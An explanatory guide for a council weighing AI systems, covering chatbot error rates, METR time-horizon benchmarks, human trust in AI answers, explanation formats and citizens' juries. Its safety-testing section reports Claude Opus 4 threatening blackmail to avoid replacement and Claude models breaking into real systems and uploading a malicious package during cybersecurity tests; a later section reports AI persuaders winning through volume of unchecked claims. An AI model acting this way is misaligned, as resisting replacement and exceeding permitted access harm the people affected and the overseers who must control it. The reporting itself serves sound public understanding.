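Aldwick's fraud software makes one kind of decision, so the council could show its mistakes in a single table. The benefits chatbot answers whatever people type, so its error rate depends on who uses it and what they ask. It may get nearly every question about opening hours right but do badly on questions from claimants who have just moved in with a partner.

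### Why a chatbot has no single error rate

Suppose council staff put the same 100 questions to the chatbot twice. The first time, its instructions tell it always to answer. The second time, they tell it to decline when the council's documents are unclear. The results here are invented:

| | Always answers | Declines when unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 85 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 3 |
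| Questions declined | 0 | 32 |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 85% | 65% |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 15% | 4% |

A supplier could truthfully call either setting the more reliable one. Claimants who would act on a wrong deadline are safer with the second, but about a third of them would have to phone the office instead, and the council needs to know whether anyone will answer. Switching off the document search would change both columns again. Lin therefore advises anyone describing what a system can do to state its tools and settings.

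Reliability also depends on how a question is phrased. A study published in November 2025 tested 24 language models on 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, the newest models were over 90% reliable at telling true statements from false ones, but had trouble when a sentence began "I believe that". Benefit claimants often write this way ("I believe I have until Friday"), so a score for plain statements could overstate the reliability of a chatbot that answers them.

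Someone also has to decide which answers count as right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people and a language model mark the same 336 short trivia answers. The two agreed on 97%, but trivia is easy to mark. Two markers might well disagree about a letter explaining a benefits decision, which could state every fact correctly and still mislead the claimant.

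### What a benchmark score is

A benchmark is a sample of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score shows how a particular model, with particular tools, did on that sample when it was tested.

One of the best-known benchmark results is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. The model's time horizon is the task length at which, according to the curve, it should succeed half the time.

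In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. A year earlier, METR had put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed, but a tenfold rise in a year matches the 3.6-month doubling time METR now reports.

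Even specialists struggle to keep up with AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. The November figure was close to the January forecast, but it comes from different tasks, so it does not show whether the forecast or the March correction was more accurate.

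The figures are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, mainly because few of the tasks were long. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to only 31 (METR, 2026), so a few tasks can change the estimate substantially. In a March note on its assumptions, METR (2026) excluded the tasks that anyone can find online, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Most of the drop came from five tasks. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the note suggests that the model was simply good at that type of problem.

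The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A briefing could safely tell a jury that the length of task AI systems can complete is growing very quickly, but should be more careful about quoting the figure of "27 hours".

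### How people misread the time horizon

The term "time horizon" invites several mistakes, and METR has published corrections to most of them:

- It is not how long an AI system runs. The hours measure human work, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.
- It marks 50% success, which is a coin toss.
- It does not guarantee success on shorter tasks. As METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the measure's limits, some work is worth handing over only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time.
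- The people METR timed were skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.
- A long pile of short jobs is not a long task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
- It describes particular kinds of work. In the January note, METR put time horizons for tasks that depend on reading a computer screen at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

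News coverage tends to lose these limits. The headline of Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, leaves out the 50% mark, and so does the article's opening. "A week" is also generous for 27 hours, which is about three and a half working days. To its credit, the same headline adds that AI "still fails the judgment test". A version for a briefing might read:

> "In November 2026 the best public AI models had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled newcomer 27 hours, if a computer could check the answer."

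### Asking for 80% instead of 50%

The length of task a system can complete drops steeply if it has to succeed more often. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted that METR's results for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. For Opus 4.6, METR's estimates were about 12 hours at 50% and a little over one hour at 80%.

METR's curve has a simple formula:

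> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^β)

The exponent β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's two results imply a β of about 0.81, which gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The first row shows that, on this curve, a system with a two-hour time horizon would fail a five-minute job about one time in sixteen. It is useful for a councillor who assumes that such a system must be safe with a job that short. The last row is useful for the opposite mistake, since it shows that the model could still finish some tasks far beyond its time horizon.

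Extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length of about half a minute, but that figure is too unreliable to quote. METR says it would need around 300 highly diverse tasks of each length to measure 99% reliability, and even a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

Part of the gap between the two standards comes from the choice of curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and pushes the 50% and 80% points apart. In the March note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 50% figure fell to 9 hours and the 80% figure rose to over 2 hours, narrowing the gap from about tenfold to roughly fourfold.

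How useful 80% reliability is depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. A programmer who can quickly test the finished code may find a tool useful even if it works only half the time. An officer checking a letter about a disputed benefit claim might need almost as long as it would take to write one.

### From test tasks to ordinary work

Most jobs have no automatic way to check the work. METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when software checked it. Its November update added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The same month, the research institute Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its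 index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. Naam compared an estimate built from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. The estimate put the best models at tasks 26.7 hours long, with 80% success, on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the real tasks were about 12 and 9 minutes long.

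The ratios probably exaggerate the gap. METR's figure in November was 27 hours at 50% success, and the length at 80% has to be shorter, so an estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% in September looks too high. Some of the tasks that staff tried may also have been impossible for anyone. But neither objection comes close to explaining a gap of that size. Because a council is buying help with ordinary work, it would learn more from testing a system on 50 of its own past cases than from any published time horizon.

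### Why long jobs go wrong

Suppose Aldwick's council wants software that processes a whole claim: it reads the form, looks up records, works out the award and drafts the letter, in 50 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a mistake at one step makes no other mistake more or less likely, the chance of getting through all 50 without an error is:

> 0.99 × 0.99 × … (50 times) = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

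If a system handles each claim in 50 steps, and each step independently has a 99% chance of success, about four claims in ten would contain a mistake. Over 100 steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to 37%. To get nine claims in ten right over 50 steps, each step would have to succeed 99.8% of the time.

The calculation is useful for anyone who finds "99%" reassuring, but real systems differ from it in two ways. First, they can catch some of their own errors. A system that tries to open a record with a mistyped number gets an error message and can try again. If it finds and repairs half of its mistakes, the effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and 78% of claims come out right.

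Errors also cluster. A thousand claims of 50 steps each involve 50,000 steps, so a 1% error rate per step means 500 errors. If those errors were scattered at random, they would affect about 395 claims. If they came in groups of five, because a confusing claim causes repeated errors, they would affect only 100. The share of correct claims would rise from about 61% to 90%, even though the error rate per step is the same.

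In METR's results, GPT-5's successes and failures cluster strongly by task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. "50% success" therefore doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every task, and running it again is little help with the tasks it always fails.

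Clustering helps the average claimant but hurts particular ones. If the system cannot handle people with two part-time jobs, it may get their claims wrong every month. An overall success rate of 90% would not show this, just as an average did not show the unequal errors of face-matching software. A jury should ask which claims fail as well as how many.

A longer time horizon also doesn't reduce the need for supervision proportionally. METR warned in a January note that a system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

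### Can people tell which answers are wrong?

Eom and colleagues found in a survey that most Americans know chatbots make mistakes. Spotting a wrong answer is much harder, and Steyvers and colleagues measured how much harder in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

Their 301 American participants each saw 40 questions with a language model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's actual accuracy and with its internal confidence, the probability the model assigns to its answer. Chatbots do not normally display that number, so people have to judge from the wording.

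On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

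The study's design may partly explain the participants' overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Participants who expected a chatbot to do as well as it does in daily life would therefore have overrated it. The design does not explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

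A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had about 60 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation. People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at judging them. A council that asks its chatbot to "explain fully" may therefore raise claimants' confidence without helping them notice a mistake.

Wording also had a strong effect on people's confidence, which fell when answers began "I am not sure" and rose when they began "I am sure." Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and found that people's estimates were closer to the truth and that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They selected these cases from existing data and did not test a chatbot with well-matched wording, so the result shows only what such a chatbot might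 achieve.

The better estimates did not lead to better decisions. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Someone who knows nothing about a subject can learn that an answer is doubtful and still have no better one. An "I'm not sure" response on Aldwick's website therefore needs to include a phone number.

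The chatbot's expressions of confidence also have to match how often it is right. "I am sure" would raise people's confidence in a wrong deadline as much as in a right one. The council can check by collecting 100 answers that the chatbot worded confidently and 100 that it hedged, and counting the errors in each group. If the two counts are similar, the wording doesn't help people judge which answers are reliable, and the council should remove it.

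The models in this study are now several generations old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes aren't necessarily easier to spot, and people may trust the newer models more. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% trusted the accuracy of chatbots at least "somewhat" on subjects such as public services, elections and health. Those figures may be high for the country as a whole, because 93% of the sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. It is also impossible to say whether "somewhat" is too much trust, since it could suit a system that is right 80% of the time or 99% of the time.

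### Safety tests and everyday use

Developers also test whether a system will do something harmful under pressure. In 2025 Anthropic published a test of its model Claude Opus 4, which played an assistant at an invented company. The model read emails revealing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to expose the affair. News outlets around the world reported that an AI system had resorted to blackmail.

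The test's designers had built the situation to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement. "Most runs" is therefore a rate for that situation, and a reader who takes it as the rate for office assistants in general will be wrong by an enormous factor. The everyday rate depends on how often such situations arise:

> everyday rate = share of real situations like the test × rate in the test

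Suppose a system threatens blackmail in 80% of test runs, and one real conversation in ten million resembles the test (both figures are invented). In a billion conversations, about 100 would resemble the test and 80 would end in a threat. Threats would be very rare for any one user, but 80 people would still have a serious problem. The weak point in this estimate is the second figure, which serves as a base rate. Nobody has measured how often real conversations resemble the test, and the test results can't be used to work it out.

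A crash test is useful for a similar reason. Few drivers will hit a concrete wall, but buyers want to know what happens if they do. Unlike a car, a language model may detect signs that a situation is staged and respond differently, so its behaviour in use could be better or worse than in the test.

For Aldwick, the result is most useful as a reason to check the chatbot's permissions. A chatbot that cannot read staff emails or send messages on its own cannot do what the model did in the test, whatever its tendencies.

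Describing an incident as "only a test" can mislead people as badly as the headlines do. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

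In *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender (2026) object to press coverage of that summer's hacking incidents. They argue that the underlying problem was poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts a company's responsibility onto its product. They are right about the phrase, which leaves out the people who set up the test. But poor security explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why they carried on despite signs that the systems were real. A fair account for a jury should include both the poor security and the fact that the models carried on, and should make clear that Anthropic was responsible for the set-up.

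A jury could not work out a rate from these four incidents alone either. It would need to know how many such tests Anthropic ran, and in how many of them the models had a live connection without the testers realising.

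## Which explanation formats help people understand

Aldwick's council has to decide whether to explain the software with a leaflet, a diagram or a label, let residents try it, or have someone answer their questions. Researchers have compared these formats for years without finding one that always works best. Their experiments show what each format is good for, and that a format can easily make people feel better informed without helping them understand.

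### Five formats and their audiences

The formats differ in what they ask the reader to do:

| What the reader does | A real example | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a text | The entry in Amsterdam's public register of algorithms for software that sorts residents' reports of problems in the street | Residents, with technical detail further down |
| Looks at a diagram | A flowchart that follows Hannah, an invented job-seeker, through the Austrian employment score | People with no expert knowledge of algorithms |
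| Scans a standard label | A "model card" for software that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates by age and gender | Mainly developers |
| Changes inputs and watches the output | A web page for altering a student's grades to see whether an admissions algorithm would still accept them | People outside the admissions office |
| Asks questions | Interviews in which a researcher answered questions about the Austrian score | Job-seekers and employment counsellors |

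The audience matters as much as the format. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short, standard documents that accompany trained models. They hoped that people affected by a model would also read its card, but the smile detector's card consists largely of technical measures such as false discovery rates. A resident would learn more from the Amsterdam entry, which covers what the software does with a report and how people oversee the software.

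### Trying a system out

In 2019 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested whether people understand an algorithm better if they can experiment with it. Their algorithm sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Of the 199 Americans in the study, some could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change, while others scrolled through 20 fixed examples. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how much each detail added to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the details that the algorithm used. Everyone then answered 12 questions about how the algorithm would behave:

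| What participants saw | Average correct answers out of 12 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| List of details only | 4.6 | 4.8 minutes |
| Fixed examples | 5.2 | 5.9 minutes |
| Fixed examples and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 minutes |
| Changeable inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 minutes |
| Changeable inputs and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 minutes |

Being able to change the inputs raised scores by about two correct answers, and the bar chart raised them by about one. Trust hardly differed between the groups. Even the best group got more than a third of the questions wrong. People who could change the inputs also spent about five minutes longer on the task, so some of their advantage may have come from the extra time.

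A later experiment by Clara Bove and colleagues had the opposite result. Interactive explanations in car insurance made understanding worse, according to Schmude and colleagues. Bove's team suggested that the subject made the difference. Most people have some idea of what a university looks for, but they may not know what an insurer considers, and so may not know which inputs to try.

For Aldwick, this format suits the fraud software better than the chatbot. A resident could change one detail of an invented claim at a time and see whether the software still flags it. The council would have to decide whether this also teaches people how to avoid being flagged. With the chatbot, residents can try only a handful of the questions that claimants will ask, and it is hard to predict the other answers from those few.

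### Pictures, text and conversation

People don't necessarily understand the format they like best. In 2021, Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues found that people without expertise preferred a visual explanation of a model's predictions to a written one but had trouble interpreting it correctly. These users understood a combination of the two better than the visual explanation alone.

A newer experiment also supports adding text to pictures, but its evidence is weaker because it relies on self-ratings. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts explaining the output of AI systems in seven scenarios, with and without a text written by a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points, both on five-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the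 most. Truss and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the charts correctly, so their results cannot confirm Szymanski's.

In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) showed the flowchart about Hannah to 30 people in Austria. Ten read written comments on it, ten heard the same information from a researcher and could interrupt, and ten clicked buttons to reveal the information. All 30 then estimated job-seekers' chances, explained how the algorithm would treat a case and discussed whether its decisions were fair.

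Format had a limited effect overall. The people who read the comments had more difficulties, and several complained about the amount of text. Those who talked with the researcher spoke more and more often related the algorithm to their own lives or other people's feelings. Of the 20 people who did not get the written version, only one would have preferred it.

Two features of the study weaken its case against text. Nobody could look back at the explanation during the tasks, which removed one of the main advantages of a leaflet, and some participants forgot parts of it. Also, three of the ten people in the conversation group were looking for work, compared with none in the text group. Job-seekers tended to respond with more empathy, so the conversation may not explain that group's greater empathy.

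### When trust rises without understanding

People may prefer one kind of explanation even when it helps them no more than another. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared two kinds in an experiment with 127 volunteers. A causal explanation gives the reasons for a decision, such as "The software flagged your claim because you reported no rent." A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, such as "If you had reported rent, the software would not have flagged your claim." Both kinds helped people predict the system's decisions better than no explanation did, and counterfactual explanations helped no more than causal ones. But people trusted the counterfactual explanations more and found them more satisfying. An organiser who only asked people which kind they liked would wrongly conclude that counterfactual explanations worked better.

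Explanations can also make people follow a system's mistakes. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and three-quarters also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people rely on the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and none of the styles made their decisions noticeably more accurate.

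*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had a more encouraging result with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Of four kinds of support, explanations by a language model led to the highest accuracy. People who read them accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers. They corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones, though this was the best rate of the four.

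One likely reason for the difference is that some explanations are easier to check. Readers can judge an argument about a logic question from the text alone. They can check little in a fluent paragraph about why a student will probably fail, because nothing in the student's record establishes whether the student will.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, fits this interpretation. The evidence behind the AI's answer mattered most to participants, whether or not they also had an explanation. They found explanations useful mainly as signs of where the AI might be less reliable. People also engaged with sources much more when the evidence appeared beside the answer than when they were given the usual links. Aldwick's chatbot could therefore show the relevant sentence from the benefits rules next to each answer, so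 that claimants can compare the two.

### How much detail to give

An explanation can add detail by covering more of a system, which Todd Kulesza and colleagues called completeness in 2013, or by describing each part more exactly, which they called soundness. An explanation of the Austrian score that described exactly how age affects it, and nothing else, would be sound but incomplete. One that listed every factor in the formula but implied that they all count equally would be more complete but less sound.

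Kulesza's team gave 17 people different explanations of a music recommendation system. Covering more of the system (completeness) helped people's mental models more than describing each part accurately (soundness). People needed more effort to follow very unsound explanations and lost trust in them. A study this small is only weak evidence, but it suggests that a briefing should mention every important part of a system before describing any one part exactly.

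Too much detail can also hide mistakes. In a much larger set of experiments on apartment prices, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found that people predicted a model's output best when they saw its workings and it used only a few facts about each apartment. But people who saw the workings were worse at noticing when the model had made a large error, apparently because they had too much to take in. A short list of warning signs may help residents spot a strange result better than the full formula would.

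Readers also draw conclusions that an explanation never stated. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each covers what the other leaves out. This could help with the Austrian score. A reader who learns that the formula gave women lower scores may conclude that women would have received less support, but the agency planned to give fewer support measures to people with the highest scores, because it expected them to find work quickly. A leaflet needs both facts, along with critics' warning that the system could still have harmed job-seekers in practice.

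### What people ask when they can ask anything

A leaflet's author has to guess what readers want to know. In their 2024 study of the Austrian score and the health wristband, which raises an alarm when an older person falls, Schmude and colleagues let the 24 participants ask whatever they liked. Participants imagined that they were voting in a small referendum on the system. They asked questions for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with a list of suggested questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners. Together they asked nearly 400 questions. The table shows some of the types:

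| Question | Times asked | Which system |
|---|---|---|
| How often is it wrong, and what are its limits? | 51 | Both about equally |
| What can it do? | 34 | Wristband (30) |
| How do I operate it? | 31 | Wristband (30) |
| Which personal details does it use, and why? | 31 | Almost all about the employment score |
| Why does anyone want to introduce it? | 18 | Mostly the employment score |
| How will it affect relations between people? | 14 | Employment score (13) |
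| How could someone misuse it? | 2 | Employment score (2) |

Participants who saw high risks tended to ask about intentions. One care worker wanted to know the point of recording that a patient was at the fridge at three o'clock. A job-seeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?"

The link between risk and intentions may partly reflect which system people were judging. Nearly everyone saw the wristband as useful and low-risk, and 11 of 12 voted for it. Only five voted for the employment score, while six voted against it and one did not vote. People may ask about an employment agency's motives because they distrust the agency, whatever they think of the software.

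A leaflet that explains only how a system works leaves out what its most worried readers want to know. It also needs a section on why the organisation wants the system, with the reasons attributed to the organisation. Schmude and colleagues report that the stated goals of the Austrian score were more efficient consultations, more effective support and less arbitrary decisions. A leaflet could present these as the agency's reasons, alongside critics' concerns, such as the warning that counsellors might rely on the score too much.

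A fixed leaflet also has an advantage over answering people's questions because it can cover matters they would not think to ask about. Participants asked how reliable the predictions were only after they had seen the suggested list, and almost nobody asked about misuse. Several felt that something was missing from their understanding but couldn't say what. After receiving all the answers, four people rated their understanding higher than before and six rated it lower, yet nine were more confident in their decision.

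This suggests combining the two. Aldwick could print a short leaflet with questions as headings, starting with those residents asked in interviews and adding a few they missed. A named person could then answer other questions by phone or at a meeting. Some participants also wanted to know what other people thought of the system, which they could learn from a group discussion but not from a leaflet.

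### What a label could borrow from medicine

The best-tested precedent for a standard label is the drug facts box, which the American physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin developed for prescription drugs. It is a table of how many people had each benefit and side effect with the drug and without it. In two randomised trials that they published with Gilbert Welch in 2009, more than 400 American adults saw real drug advertisements. One group got the usual page of small print with them, and the other got the box instead:

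| | With the box | With the small print |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective than the other | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the more effective drug | 68% | 31% |
| Knew how much a statin lowers the risk of heart problems | 72% | 9% |

These differences are far larger than any in the AI experiments, partly because the box gave people new information as well as a better layout. The small print in drug advertisements usually leaves out how well the drug works. The results are still encouraging for AI, because the public often lacks information about how well AI systems work too.

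An AI label could most usefully copy the comparison between having the product and not having it. A supplier's brochure may give a chatbot's accuracy, but the council's choice is between the chatbot and its existing phone line. Aldwick's label might contain these invented results:

| 50 test questions about deadlines | Chatbot | Phone staff |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 46 | 47 |
| Wrong answers | 4 | 1 |
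| No answer | 0 | 2 |
| Usual wait | None | 25 minutes |

A resident can see from this that the chatbot saves time but gives more wrong answers. The accuracy figure alone, 92%, would show neither.

Other features of the drug box are harder to copy. A pill's ingredients stay the same from year to year, but a supplier can replace a chatbot's model overnight. Each box covers one drug for one condition, while people use a general chatbot for thousands of purposes. The figures in the box come from trials that drug companies have to run and submit to a regulator before they can sell the drug, but a council may have only the supplier's own tests of a chatbot.

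These problems make a single label for a general-purpose model impractical, but a label for one deployed system and one use could work. It would need to state when the test was done, who ran it and when the label expires, for example after six months or whenever someone changes the model, its instructions or its documents. It should also list untested uses, because residents who see good results for questions about deadlines might otherwise trust the chatbot with questions about appeals.

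There is some evidence that people act on such warnings. In a 2011 trial with nearly 3,000 American adults, Schwartz and Woloshin added a short explanation that the risks of new drugs may not be known yet, and the share who chose the older of two heartburn drugs rose from about a third to about half. A line such as "The council replaced the model in October and has not retested it" might have a similar effect, but nobody seems to have tried it.

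A label inside the product could update itself. The chatbot that Patkar and colleagues built showed an energy estimate before the user sent a message and another with each reply. A label that changes with every message can look more exact than it is. The chatbot calculated its numbers from the length of the text and public estimates of energy use, without measuring electricity.

### Chatbots that explain AI

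A chatbot could in principle combine the advantages of the leaflet and the conversation. It can answer questions at any hour, rephrase an explanation repeatedly, and use examples from the person's life. A shy resident may also find it easier to admit confusion to a chatbot than to a room of neighbours.

Good explainers also check what the listener has understood, and chatbots have not done this reliably. Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, had 277 people learn about sleep, black holes or a board game from a chatbot. Some of them used a version instructed to find out what they didn't know and adapt to it. This version asked more questions, and people sent it slightly more messages (an average of 9.3 instead of 8.2). It improved understanding in some cases, but it checked people's understanding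 inconsistently and tended to lecture, with replies that averaged 12 sentences. The model, Llama 3.1, is now old, and newer ones probably do better. A council can test a chatbot by giving it to one group of residents and the leaflet to another, then setting both groups the same prediction test.

Chatbots also make mistakes, and a resident learning about a system will have trouble spotting them. Schmude and colleagues point out that public information about a system may be contradictory, so a chatbot would need some rule for choosing between sources. Explaining why an organisation wants a system is even harder, because the chatbot would have to represent several points of view fairly.

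Persuasion is a more serious concern. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations, most of them about British policy issues. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved people's opinions by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity.

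The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People could barely tell when a persuader was making things up, and felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

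Unlike a council's explainer, these AI systems were instructed to persuade. The results still matter because an ordinary explainer also supplies a lot of information quickly, and a resident's feeling of having learned something is not evidence that the information was true. The effect on opinions fades, but it could still influence a vote held the following week. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

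The company behind a chatbot may also have an interest in the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence public disputes by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A chatbot could help its supplier without arguing for a position or saying anything false. If residents ask Aldwick's chatbot whether the council should keep it, the supplier's instructions could lead it to mention the shorter waits first and the wrong deadlines only if someone asks. None of these experiments tested whether chatbots describe their makers' products too positively, so the council should neither assume that they do nor rule it out.

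A chatbot is therefore safer as a supplement to a leaflet than as a replacement for it. The council could take several precautions:

- Use a model from a company with no stake in the decision, and publish its instructions.
- Have it answer from documents that both supporters and opponents have checked, and show the relevant passage beside each answer.
- Keep its answers short. In the persuasion experiments this removed the AI's advantage over trained debaters, although people also felt that they learned less.
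- Let supporters and opponents read a sample of its answers before the vote, with residents' names removed.

The chatbot also needs an instruction for when people want it to decide for them. In the interviews about the Austrian score and the wristband, one participant asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" If someone asks the chatbot this, it should decline to choose, give the main reasons on each side and offer the phone number of someone at the council.

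## Explanations inside citizens' juries and other deliberations

An explanation in a citizens' jury, unlike one in a leaflet, also depends on the people who set the question, choose the witnesses and run the discussion. Any of them can correct a misleading picture of an AI system or introduce one.

### How information reaches participants

Organisers choose the question, and their choice can rule out some answers. In Brussels, a jury considered an AI system that would decide who gets electricity during a brownout, when there is too little for everyone. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, report that they told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards of "a lot of bias on a lot of different levels", mainly because of this restriction. The jury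 finished with seven principles, each stating what "the AI system must" do, so the list doesn't show whether the jurors would have preferred to leave the decision to people.

Organisers also write or select the briefing. The Brussels jurors took home a folder of plain-language sources, and Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that choosing its contents was somewhat arbitrary. In the workshop described in the Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen workshop artificial intelligence in public services*, the Board wrote the three stories that residents discussed and supplied the moderators for all five groups. If a story made the existing service look worse than it is, a moderator from the same organisation might be slow to point it out. One safeguard is outside review, as in two English juries in 2019, where three people with no stake in the result checked every scenario, talk and questionnaire for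 bias (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

Organisers decide whose knowledge counts when they choose witnesses. The Brussels jury heard a computer scientist and a legal scholar. The organisers left out members of local energy-sharing schemes, partly for practical reasons and partly because of their own assumptions about who is an expert. At an American assembly on AI in local government, the speakers included a city councillor who also works for Dell and the head of a company called Civic Marketplace (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*). Norway's former prime minister also spoke, because she happened to be in town. Participants could weigh a speaker's claims better if the programme stated the speaker's interests, though none of this means that anyone misled them.

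Members of the People's Panel on AI, which the campaign group Connected by Data organised in London in 2023, instead went to talks at the AI Fringe, a series of events around the British government's AI Safety Summit. Speakers at such events are not trying to steer a jury, but often assume knowledge that newcomers lack.

Participants can fill gaps in a briefing by asking questions, if someone can answer them. The Brussels jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would decide. The organisers couldn't say, because nobody had designed the system yet. The jurors instead wrote stories about the future and illustrated them with an image generator. Such pictures help people imagine consequences, but they can also make an undecided design look finished.

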